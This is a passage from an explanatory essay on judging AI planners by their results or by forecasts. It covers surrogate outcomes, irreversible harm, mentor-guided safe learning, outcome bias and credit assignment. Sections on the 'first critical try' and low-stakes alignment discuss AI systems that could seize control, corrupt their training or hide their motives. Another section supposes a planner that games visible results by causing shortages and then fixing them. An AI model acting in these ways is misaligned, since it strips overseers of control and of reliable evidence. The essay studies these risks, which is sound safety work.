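3. Compare the average index of people who received the treatment with that of people who did not.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1. If, in older records, each extra maths point goes with a 1.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra reading point with a 1 percentage point higher chance, the predicted effect on graduation is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but Athey and colleagues describe this calculation for simple linear cases.

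The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. The experiment has to compare similar people, which random assignment ensures. The surrogates together have to satisfy the Prentice criterion. And the link between early and late results has to be the same in the experiment as in the older records. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers cannot use the two data sets to check the Prentice criterion, because neither contains both the treatment and the late result. In the class-size example, the criterion would fail if smaller classes raised earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't measure.

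"The Surrogate Index" tests a method for estimating long-term effects from early results, using a job-training programme that ran in four parts of California. The test hid Riverside's long-term results and used data from the other three places to learn how early results relate to late ones. Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the real effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. However, the other three places ran the same kind of programme in the same state, so a plan that works in an unfamiliar way would be a harder test.

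*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also reports success with a surrogate index in a business setting. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Decisions that aimed only to increase revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing approach. Early revenue was useful only when combined with other information about what it implied for later revenue.

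More data would not necessarily fix a bad index. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), an index can overestimate long-term effects even if the whole effect of the treatment passes through the early results. This happens when something unmeasured influences both the early results and the long-term outcome. People with more free time, for example, may use a website more this week and still be using it next year. Their records make it look as though getting people to use the site more would keep them as customers. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for such influences, but it needs further assumptions.

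### What the reviewer still has to predict

On online platforms, early results usually point in the right direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. But two months is still not very long. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off some of the measures that demoted clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month, those users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active.

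Workshop participants agreed that such reversals are rare and tend to occur in particular situations, such as changes to the quality of content. They also warned that simple early measurements can perform poorly for new products or radical changes. Reviewers also have the most reason to doubt forecasts in these cases. Surrogates may make it easy to judge an AI planner whose plans resemble past ones, but they may stop predicting later outcomes if the planner invents new methods.

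With a surrogate, the water board has to judge what a clean lead strip implies instead of predicting what the new chemical will do. This is usually easier, because the board can look up how strips have performed with other chemicals. But the vote can still depend on that judgment. In the author's last calculation, the treatment has a 5% chance of corroding the pipes. With the earlier gain of 1 unit and loss of 50, the board should go ahead only if that chance is below about 2%.

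Suppose the strips give a warning for 80% of corrosive chemicals and, wrongly, for 10% of safe ones. If they show no warning, the chance of corrosion falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

and the board should approve the treatment. If the strips detect only half of corrosive chemicals of this new type, the chance after a clean strip is 2.8%, and the board should refuse. The strip looks the same in both cases. To know which figure applies, the board needs records of similar chemicals where somebody waited to see what happened to the pipes. Sigerson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about online platforms: there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, even for finding out which surrogates to trust.

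## Results that cannot be undone

Waiting for results does less damage if somebody can reverse what the plan did in the meantime, or at least limit the harm, as premise 3 requires. In the water example, the city can easily switch back to the old chemical, but nobody can remove the lead that children have already absorbed. The city can also replace corroded pipes, though that may take years and cost far more than the cheaper chemical saved.

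Results can be more or less irreversible, depending on how much money or effort it takes to undo them, how long that takes and how much harm remains afterwards. The size of the effect also matters, since many permanent effects are trivial, such as using up a postage stamp. Leaks of information are hard to reverse. Fixing the Medicare portal can keep later intruders out, but it cannot make the files that OpenAI's agent opened private again.

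### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness without knowing how much people will later value it. A developer can build on wild land next year, but cannot turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. Waiting keeps both options open, which is valuable if the decision maker will know more later. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year. The OECD calls this value "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

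Suppose a plan brings a benefit of 1 unit at once. Later it brings 10 more units with a probability of 0.7, or a loss of 20 with a probability of 0.3. Acting now is worth

1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 2

If the reviewer can find out beforehand which result is coming, waiting gives up the immediate unit but avoids the loss, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the reviewer learns nothing by waiting, it is worth only 7 − 6 = 1. A reviewer who overlooks the chance to learn will therefore compare 2 for acting now with 1 for waiting, and act too soon.

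*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two measures of this advantage. The quasi-option value is what learning adds if the reviewer waits, here 7 − 1 = 6. The option value that economists use for business investments is the net gain from waiting instead of acting now, here 7 − 2 = 5. The second is smaller by the 1 unit of immediate benefit that waiting gives up.

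The same example shows how to calculate the "acceptable cost" in the definition of an irreversible effect. Suppose the reviewer can act now and, if the plan turns out badly, prevent the whole loss of 20 at a cost of c. Acting now is then worth 1 + 7 − 0.3c, which is more than waiting is worth if c is below about 3.3. In that case, it makes sense to act first and judge the plan by its results. Otherwise, the reviewer should first find out whether the plan is likely to turn out badly.

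Waiting isn't always the cautious choice, though. The OECD points out that costs, like benefits, can be irreversible, as when a company builds equipment it cannot convert to another use. Delay can also do permanent harm if, for example, a patient dies before a drug becomes available. In the example above, acting now would be better than waiting if the immediate benefit were more than 6 units.

### When only a trial provides the information

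Often the reviewer cannot learn the result without running some of the plan. Suppose a pilot with 10% of the plan shows what the rest will do. It earns 0.1 units at once, and the reviewer expands the plan only if the pilot goes well. Its value depends on how much of the harm it causes:

| Choice | Immediate benefit | Later result if good (70%) | Later result if bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
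| Act fully now | 1 | 10 | −20 | 2 |
| Learn first, then choose | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Pilot, harm in proportion to exposure | 0.1 | 10 | −2 | 6.5 |
| Pilot, full harm from any exposure | 0.1 | 10 | −20 | 1.1 |

If harm is proportional to exposure, the pilot is nearly as good as learning in advance, and a smaller pilot would be even better if it were still informative. If any exposure causes the full harm, the pilot is worse than a full launch because it risks the same loss for a tenth of the immediate benefit. Between these extremes, the pilot is better than a full launch if it causes less than 85% of the full harm.

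Treating one district first keeps the harm roughly proportional to the size of the pilot, since most of the lead reaches only the people who live there. Stocking a single lake with a fertile foreign fish could do nearly as much harm as the full plan if rivers connect the lake to the rest of the country. Publishing a dangerous discovery to a small audience has the same problem, because any reader can pass it on. The reviewer has to know which kind of plan this is before the pilot starts, because the pilot's results would come too late.

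### Why learning by trial and error assumes recoverable mistakes

Most mathematical guarantees for learning from experience assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most methods with such guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour and see what works. That is reasonable if actions have no lasting effects or the learner can start again after each attempt, but not for training a surgical robot, which could permanently injure a patient.

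*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner must choose between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Ignoring either action might mean missing Heaven, but trying it might lead to Hell. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a good result.

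Some researchers avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by judging a learner only on how well it does from its current situation. By that standard, a learner whose mistake has left it with only equally bad options is performing perfectly.

An AI system can also meet the usual standard of successful learning while causing too much harm. Researchers generally want a learner's total loss to grow more slowly than its number of decisions, so that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Suppose a system's expected number of fatal accidents after T decisions is √T, which is 100 accidents in 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in a million. The average number of accidents per decision falls from 1% to 0.1%, which counts as successful learning even though the expected total keeps rising.

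For irreparable harm, the total chance of catastrophe has to shrink. Keeping it to 1% over a million decisions requires an average risk of about one in 100 million per decision. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round:

chance of avoiding catastrophe overall = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T

The chance of getting through the first decision safely is m₁, the chance of getting through the second if the first went well is m₂, and so on. The total risk cannot fall as a run continues. The goal is instead for the total risk to be lower in runs that the learner knows will be longer, so a learner with a long run ahead must be more careful from the start.

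### What asking for help achieves

In both papers the learner can consult a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The goals are to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor and to ask for help less and less often.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that, in general, a learner that seldom asks a mentor for help cannot avoid catastrophe. Situations might fall into many groups, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one, where advice about one group doesn't help with the others. The learner would then have no advice for most groups and would have to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would have avoided it every time.

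They then show that the goals become achievable under two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern that a learner could pick up in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Advice must also carry over between similar situations, so that if the mentor's action was right in situation y, using it in situation x adds a risk of at most

L × (distance between x and y)

for some fixed number L. A spot 3 mm wide on an X-ray, for example, should carry about the same cancer risk as an otherwise similar spot 3.1 mm wide. The learner mostly follows its best guess about what the mentor would do. If the current situation is too far from every earlier one where the mentor chose that action, it asks.

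With this method, the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the run gets longer, and so does the share of decisions on which it needs help. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to learners that must also earn high rewards in a world with permanent effects. It compares the learner with a mentor who started from the same place and followed their own path, so a learner that gets stuck in a bad state it can't leave gets no credit for doing well there.

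But the need for help can fall very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, the 2025 paper's bound for avoiding catastrophe implies that halving the share of decisions that need help takes 64 times as many decisions if two numbers describe each situation, and about four million times as many if ten do. A learner may need fewer in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The learner in the catastrophe model never sees any results. Plaut and his co-authors assume this because people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The learner gets all its information from the mentor, who must know the safe action beforehand. Their solution to irreversible harm is therefore closer to forecast-based review than to outcome-based review, with the learner limiting how often it consults the reviewer. If the planner understands the situation better than any available mentor, it is guaranteed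 only to do about as well as that mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

### What doing nothing achieves

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider a learner that has no mentor but can always decline to act. Its reward is 0 if it declines and at most 1 if it acts, but there is no limit on how much it can lose by acting. The learner starts with a policy that works in one familiar situation, and rewards can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

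A learner that acts in the first round whatever the situation can provably have an infinite expected loss. This happens if very unfamiliar situations are common enough and losses keep growing with distance from the familiar situation. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, even a cautious learner cannot find out whether acting is safe without risking an enormous loss, so no method can guarantee good performance.

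Their method falls between those extremes. It sets a boundary around the familiar situation and never acts outside it. Within the boundary, it divides situations into small groups and acts in each until the results show that acting there does more harm than good. The boundary's radius grows with the logarithm of the planned number of decisions, so going from a thousand decisions to a million only doubles it.

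This method judges actions by their results, but only where the possible severity of a mistake is already known. It also assumes that inaction is harmless, which is plausible for a shopping assistant but false for an AI system halfway through landing an aircraft. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, because a long enough run can always make up for a loss. That may not hold for a real catastrophe, which could leave nobody to continue the run.

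### What a clean record shows

People often treat a long run without disasters as evidence of safety. Suppose a plan has a fixed chance p of disaster each time it runs, and n independent runs have all gone well. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make this record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a plan runs 300 times without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence bound on its risk of disaster is still about 1% per run. The true risk may be much lower, but these runs alone don't rule out a 1% risk, which would mean about 100 disasters in 10,000 runs.

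The number of clean trials a reviewer needs grows with the size of the possible harm. With a gain of 1 unit and a loss of 50, the water treatment was worthwhile only if the chance of corrosion was below one in 51. Getting the upper bound on that chance below one in 51 takes about 150 clean trials. If the loss were 5,000 units, it would take about 15,000. If the true risk were right at the limit, running that many trials would cause three disasters on average. A reviewer therefore cannot safely build up such a record for the plans that could do the most harm.

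The formula also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble later ones. Results from treating 300 homes in one district are weak evidence about another district with different pipes, and 300 runs of an AI model may all lack the one condition that makes it misbehave. If a disaster would have ended a project, no surviving project has had one, however risky it was.

Near misses could provide more evidence, since an airline may see many near-collisions for every crash. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept that people can sometimes detect "close calls", but they doubt that anyone could observe the exact probability of catastrophe. To estimate the risk of disaster from a count of near misses, a reviewer needs to know how often near misses lead to disasters, and there may be no data on that for a new type of AI plan.

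### The dispute over the first critical try

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it has to work on the "first critical try", because once an AI system is capable enough to kill everyone, a failure leaves nobody to correct it. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but he expects some of the most important problems to appear only in stronger ones.

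In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the first critical try has to succeed. He rejects the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and says Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims.

Carlsmith notes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try too, because a drinker killed by poison could not learn from it. People don't worry about this, because poison is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer situations that were similar enough. In his view, the central worry about AI is that safer situations might not be similar enough, perhaps because AI systems would work against attempts to learn about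 their motives.

This is an informal version of the assumption that advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut and his co-authors can prove that their learner is safe because they assume that the risk grows only gradually as situations become less similar. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems will behave very differently once they are powerful enough to take over. Experiments on weaker systems can provide useful evidence of how well past lessons have carried over to each new generation. But they cannot directly test the step to a system that could take over, because that test would itself be the critical try.

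Part of this disagreement is about how much trial and error can reveal before anything irreversible happens. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth imagines asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that people can build at home. The generator works in every test, and its owner posts the plans online without ever thinking to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. By the time anyone discovers the problem, the plans have spread widely.

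Having the AI system warn the reviewer may not be enough. Wentworth also imagines a medieval lord watching a more knowledgeable person make gunpowder. If one AI system tells the lord that the powder will explode and another tells him that it will give him visions, he doesn't know enough to tell which is right. To test the powder, he would have to mix explosives in his backyard on the instructions of a system he has no reason to trust.

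Wentworth thinks that relying on trial and error to align human-level AI will almost certainly fail. A commenter objects that he treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it may work to some degree. A method that fixes some problems and hides others could still make the difference between success and failure. Wentworth replies that companies will fix the problems people notice anyway, so research on those problems adds little. This reply gives researchers a reason to work on something else, but it doesn't show that the remaining problems are fatal.

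*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response, considers whether developers could start with a moderately powerful AI system that usually accepts correction and carefully work towards one that always does, but says that trying to build a superintelligence of that kind would probably fail. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that at least some parts of a design will depend on a theory that has to work on the first high-stakes attempt.

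### When individual decisions are low-stakes

Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* describes the conditions under which correcting an AI system after its mistakes would be enough. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions it makes before training catches up with its latest behaviour. Over T decisions, the goal is for the system to fall short of a well-aligned one by no more than about

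ρ × k × √T

Suppose a decision can cost at most $100 and retraining lags by 1,000 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the limit over 100 million decisions is about $1 billion, or $10 per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, the limit per decision falls to $1. If a single decision could cost everything the system will ever be worth, ρ would be so large that the limit would not rule out total loss.

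The retraining also has to keep working, so Christiano's conditions rule out AI systems that can quickly corrupt their training or seize control. He does not claim the real world meets these conditions. He proposes solving the low-stakes case as one part of alignment and handling catastrophes as the other, so his essay is compatible with there being a first critical try. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because things could get worse in thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

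Developers could try to make the real world more like this case by limiting what any AI system can do. Carlsmith thinks they should aim never to have a single system that could take over if it tried. It would be harder to rule out a takeover by several systems acting together, particularly if people rely on some of them to restrain the others. Systems might also seize power around the same time without coordinating, perhaps because a war gives all of them an opportunity. If their attempts came months apart, people would have more time to regain control after each one. Limiting what systems can do helps meet the other half of premise 3, since it bounds the harm when nobody can undo it, but setting the limits requires forecasting what the systems can do.

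### When penalties after the harm fail

The law has long faced a similar choice. Courts can make people pay for harm after it occurs, or a regulator can set safety rules beforehand. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that help decide between them:

- If those who carry out a risky activity understand it much better than the regulator does, liability works better.
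- If they could not pay for all the harm they might cause, regulation works better.
- If they might escape a lawsuit, regulation works better.
- Administrative costs usually favour liability, because most of them arise only when there is harm.

Outcome-based review is attractive mainly because a reviewer who understands less than the planner would rather set a penalty for bad results than write rules for a plan that only the planner understands.

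Legal penalties imposed after the fact fail to deter very large harms. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster. The precaution is worth it, since the expected harm is $10 million. But if the company has only $50 million, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is just $0.5 million and it saves money by skipping the precaution. If a disaster would also have only a 50% chance of leading to a successful lawsuit, the company's expected loss falls to $0.25 million. Raising the penalty won't help, because the company cannot pay it.

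People who cause harm may escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread over many victims, appears years later or has several possible causes. All three could be true of lead in the water. Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can pay. Similarly, a developer can penalise an AI system for real or simulated disasters that happen in training, but not for one that destroys the developer's ability to train it.

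Shavell favoured using regulation alongside liability rather than in place of it, because regulators make mistakes too. For an AI planner, that could mean reviewing actions by their predicted consequences if they might cause more harm than anyone could repair, and reviewing the rest by their observed outcomes.

### Predicting only whether an action is reversible

Requiring a full forecast only for actions flagged as irreversible seems to make the reviewer's job easier, because the reviewer first has to predict only whether an action is reversible, not whether it is a good idea. Suppose a planner proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are irreversible. The reviewer recognises 95 of those and mistakenly flags 10% of the reversible ones, so 1,085 actions need a full forecast instead of 10,000. But five irreversible actions go ahead without one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm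 those five can do, and the reviewer is most likely to miss kinds of action that nobody has seen before.

An AI system could learn from experience which changes are irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that looks at the order of events. If one state always comes before another, the system infers that the change is irreversible. It might learn this way that a broken vase does not become whole again. The method needs no theory of why vases break, but it needs records of similar changes. It can also wrongly treat a change as irreversible just because it has never been reversed. If a factory has never gone back to an old process, for example, the records don't show whether it could.

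Judging reversibility takes little knowledge when something outside the plan guarantees it. If an agent can only change a copy of a database, the reviewer needs to check that the agent cannot reach anything else, but doesn't have to understand what it does to the copy. Reversibility is harder to judge for actions in the wider world. Even for software tools, which are much simpler than a city's water supply, two sets of reversibility labels in Waghmare and Sufi's work agreed only about half the time.

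To judge whether the water treatment is reversible, the board has to know whether the pipes might corrode before anyone notices, whether lead would then enter the water, and whether the lead would harm children. It would ask the same questions in a full forecast. The board can skip estimating the savings and might need only an upper limit on the harm instead of an exact probability, but it still has to think of lead. The owner of Wentworth's fusion generator would probably have called the plan reversible because anyone can switch a generator off.

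A reviewer could instead treat every unfamiliar action as irreversible, as the learners described above ask for help or decline to act in unfamiliar situations. But to recognize an unfamiliar action, the reviewer must know which differences matter. The new chemical may resemble the old one in price and dose but react differently with lead. This approach would also send the most original plans back to forecast-based review, although their consequences are the hardest for the reviewer to predict.

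## Telling a good plan from a lucky one

Even when a plan is safe to try and its results arrive promptly, the results may have little to do with the plan. To credit them to the plan, as premise 4 requires, the reviewer has to work out this difference:

effect = what happened with the plan − what would have happened without it

The second term is the counterfactual, which nobody observes. Suppose lead in the first district rises from 4 units to 7 after the water board changes the treatment. If lead would otherwise have stayed at 4, the treatment added 3 units. But suppose the city also switched rivers, and over the same months lead rose from 5 units to 7 in a district that kept the old treatment. If the river added 2 units in both districts, the new treatment added only 1.

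The second estimate is probably better, but it assumes that the new river affects both districts equally. If the first district has older pipes that react more strongly to the river water, the treatment may have added nothing. To tell whether it did, the board needs to know how river water acts on old pipes, which is part of a world model. The board still has to predict that effect, though the second district makes the prediction easier.

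### How much one success shows

Luck can mislead a reviewer even if nothing else in the city changes. Suppose good plans succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 60%, and the reviewer starts out thinking that a plan is equally likely to be good or bad. After one success, the probability that it is good is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

One failure lowers the probability to 33%, so a failure is more informative here than a success. If the reviewer can use the same plan ten times, the record is still ambiguous unless it is very good or very bad:

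| Successes in ten | Probability that the plan is good |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 8 | 71% |
| 9 | 87% |
| 10 | 95% |

A bad plan succeeds at least eight times in ten about 17% of the time. To tell two such plans apart with a standard test, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the reviewer needs about this many results from each:

7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 79

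The 7.85 comes from the two error rates. A shop that reorders stock every day can collect 80 results in under three months, but a city that carries out a plan once gets only one.

The calculation also requires knowing how often bad plans succeed. If they succeeded only 20% of the time, a single success would raise the probability that the plan was good to 80% instead of 57%.

Picking the planner with the best record makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose a developer tests ten plans from each of 20 planners, and every plan is bad but has a 60% chance of succeeding anyway. There is about a 61% chance that at least one planner succeeds nine or ten times, and the developer would probably choose that one.

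### Judging a decision after seeing its result

Reviewers don't make these calculations in their heads, and knowing the result distorts their judgement of whether the plan was sensible. The classic evidence is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003). Students in Israel read 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. For some students, the description ended with a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false.

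Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won said that, judging by the passage, a victory had been 57.2% likely. This effect, called hindsight bias, appeared in all 24 such comparisons across the experiments, and the reported outcome seemed more likely by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant it was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. The average rating was 5.78 among students who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

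Fischhoff told another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 percentage points more likely than uninformed students did, which was not significantly less than the increase without that instruction. When he asked 94 others to guess how uninformed students had answered, the increase was 8.7 points.

Some increase could be reasonable, since a result can teach a judge about similar events, as Fischhoff allows. But these students were supposed to reconstruct what someone could have known beforehand, and they largely failed. A planner who took a reasonable risk can therefore look careless to a reviewer. Fischhoff calculates that hearing of an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. If that held for the water plan, a board that would have put the risk of corrosion at 1.5% beforehand would put it at about 3% afterwards.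 The earlier limit for approving the plan was about 2%, so the board would now think the planner should never have proposed it. These figures are only illustrative, because Fischhoff's outcomes were much more likely than the corrosion.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies found hindsight bias in many experimental and real settings. The bias is probably real, but its size in any particular review is hard to predict. The 2025 article also says that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce it.

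A reviewer who knows the true odds can still be swayed by the outcome. In the heart-operation experiment described earlier, Baron and Hershey had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 to 3, with the odds stated. Across all the cases, the same decision scored an average of 0.70 higher when it turned out well than when it turned out badly. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven still showed a significant outcome bias.

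In another experiment, Baron and Hershey used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect the decision maker of knowing more than the judge. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, the students learned what the gamble would have paid. They rated this decision 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won. So even a reviewer who knew how the rejected option would have turned out might judge the decision unfairly, because that result also depends on luck.

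Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. On the −3 to 3 scale, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when the patient survived and 0.68 when he died. Most thought they should take the outcome into account, but even among the 44 who thought they should not, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. This is much better evidence than the original study of 20 students, although it covers only one scenario.

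A reviewer who doesn't know the odds a planner faced should treat a single success as weak evidence that the plan was good. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) reports that some management experts conclude that outcomes are "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality", but that goes too far for such a reviewer.

### Why prevention gets little credit

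The value of a preventive plan depends entirely on what would have happened without it. Suppose a city can spend $1 million on a flood barrier that will last for one year, and there is a 10% chance of a flood that would do $150 million of damage. The barrier saves $15 million in expectation, but nine times out of ten there is no flood and a reviewer sees only the bill. Even if the flood comes and the barrier holds, the reviewer still has to estimate the damage it prevented.

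Voters seem to have trouble telling good plans from lucky ones when they judge governments. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US election results with disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. The researchers estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of future damage, and they argue that voters' behaviour leads governments to underinvest in preparedness.

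The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on a 2022 study, argues that the public wants preparedness more than legislators think. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which doesn't imply that voters prefer relief to prevention. People who value prevention may still be unable to tell whether a particular government's preparations were useful or wasted money, while relief is easy to see.

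An AI planner trained on visible results would face a similar incentive. One plan might let a shop run out of stock and then arrange an emergency delivery, while another orders early and the week passes normally. A reviewer who compares each result with the moment before the planner acted will reward the emergency delivery more, because it visibly fixed a shortage. The reviewer should start the comparison before the shortage, but then has to decide whether the shop would have run out without the early order.

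### What happened to the refused plans

A reviewer never sees the results of plans it refuses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only approved plans get a label such as "success" or "failure".

Suppose a reviewer considers 100 proposals and approves 40, of which 32 succeed. Whether that 80% success rate reflects good judgment depends on how many of the 60 rejected proposals would have succeeded. The reviewer chose well if only 15 would have, but did no better than picking at random if 48 would have. Judging reviewers by the success rate of the plans they approve also encourages them to refuse anything doubtful. A reviewer who approved only the ten safest proposals might have a higher success rate, even after rejecting many good plans.

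The problem also makes some mistakes last longer than others. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a type of plan works will approve some and see them fail, but one who wrongly believes that it fails will refuse every such plan and never see evidence of the mistake. The same happens to an AI reviewer whose developers train it only on the results of approved plans.

One solution is to approve some of the refused plans at random. If the reviewer tries 12 of the 60 and nine succeed, the best estimate is that 45 of the 60 would have succeeded. With only 12 trials, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, but even at the low end, the reviewer had been refusing many workable plans. The choice has to be random, because a reviewer that picks the most promising refusals learns only about those. Random approval is reasonable when a bad plan would waste a little money, but a reviewer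 that refused a plan because it might poison people can't approve it just to check.

### Which step deserves the credit

A long plan may succeed because of one step and despite another. If a planner takes 50 steps and the pipes corrode, the reviewer can't tell from the outcome whether the choice of chemical, the dose or the instructions to operators caused it. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem. Zhang (2026) counts 56 recent methods for dealing with it in language models in *From Reasoning to Agentic*.

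The usual approach gives more credit to steps closer to the result. In a simple version, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. If the planner chose the chemical at step 10 and the corrosion appeared at step 50, the choice gets about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰) of the last step's weight. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) says this rule may be too simple for complex environments. A planner trained this way might change its final instructions many times before it changed the chemical.

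Ramesh and colleagues work on methods for working backward from a result to the actions that were critical to it. The basic idea is to compare how often the planner takes an action overall with how often it took that action in runs that ended in a certain result. If a planner chooses one chemical in 30% of all runs but chose it in 60% of the runs that ended in corrosion, the chemical probably contributed. The comparison doesn't depend on how long ago the choice was made, but it requires many runs of the same task.

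Another approach is to return to one step, change it and run the rest again. Suppose the plan succeeds in 80% of reruns with one choice and in 60% with another. As before, it takes about 80 reruns of each to tell them apart reliably, so testing one alternative at each of 20 steps would take about 3,200 reruns. That may be practical for a mathematics problem, but it is much harder for an agent that acts in the world, which can't return to the moment before it emailed a supplier, for example. Zhang lists limited replay among the reasons why credit assignment is harder for such agents.

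Even perfect reruns don't settle how to divide the credit. Suppose the water plan works only if both the chemical and the dose are right. Removing either one makes the plan fail, so each seems to deserve all the credit. If either one would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither seems to deserve any. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each step contributes when it is added, across every possible order of adding the steps. In both cases, it gives the chemical and the dose half the credit each.

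In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) apply this idea to counterfactuals and argue that existing methods often fail to separate the agent's skill from luck in its environment. But calculating an exact Shapley value requires knowing what would have happened with every combination of steps, and 20 steps have more than a million combinations. Most of those results would have to come from a model, so again the reviewer's credit assignments can be only as accurate as its predictions.

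### Comparing plans at random

When a reviewer can use a plan many times, they can test it with a randomised comparison like the A/B tests described earlier. A chain with 160 shops could toss a coin for each one to decide whether it gets the new stock-ordering system. Some shops will have better managers or more customers, but on average the coin spreads these advantages evenly between the two groups. The shops without the system then show roughly what would have happened without it, and nobody has to understand why some shops do better. About 80 shops in each group would be enough to tell an 80% success rate from a 60% one.

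The water board has far fewer units to compare. Suppose it picks three of six districts at random for the new treatment, which it can do in 20 ways. Even if the treatment is harmless, lead will end up higher in all three treated districts than in any of the others one time in 20. No clearer ranking is possible, so the board can get stronger evidence only by also considering the size of the differences, which again requires assumptions about how much lead normally varies.

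Randomisation lets evaluators estimate a plan's average effect, but it gives them little evidence of why the plan worked in a particular place. A plan that only one city can carry out, or that a planner will never propose again, has no comparison group.

### Scoring the forecaster instead of the plan

A reviewer can assess different one-off plans together if the same planner or adviser makes a forecast for each. The reviewer can record the forecasts before the plans run and score them once the results are known. The scores show how well the forecaster predicted the results, and the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether each plan was good or lucky.

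The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a simple way to do this. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is

(p − 1)² if it happens, and p² if it doesn't

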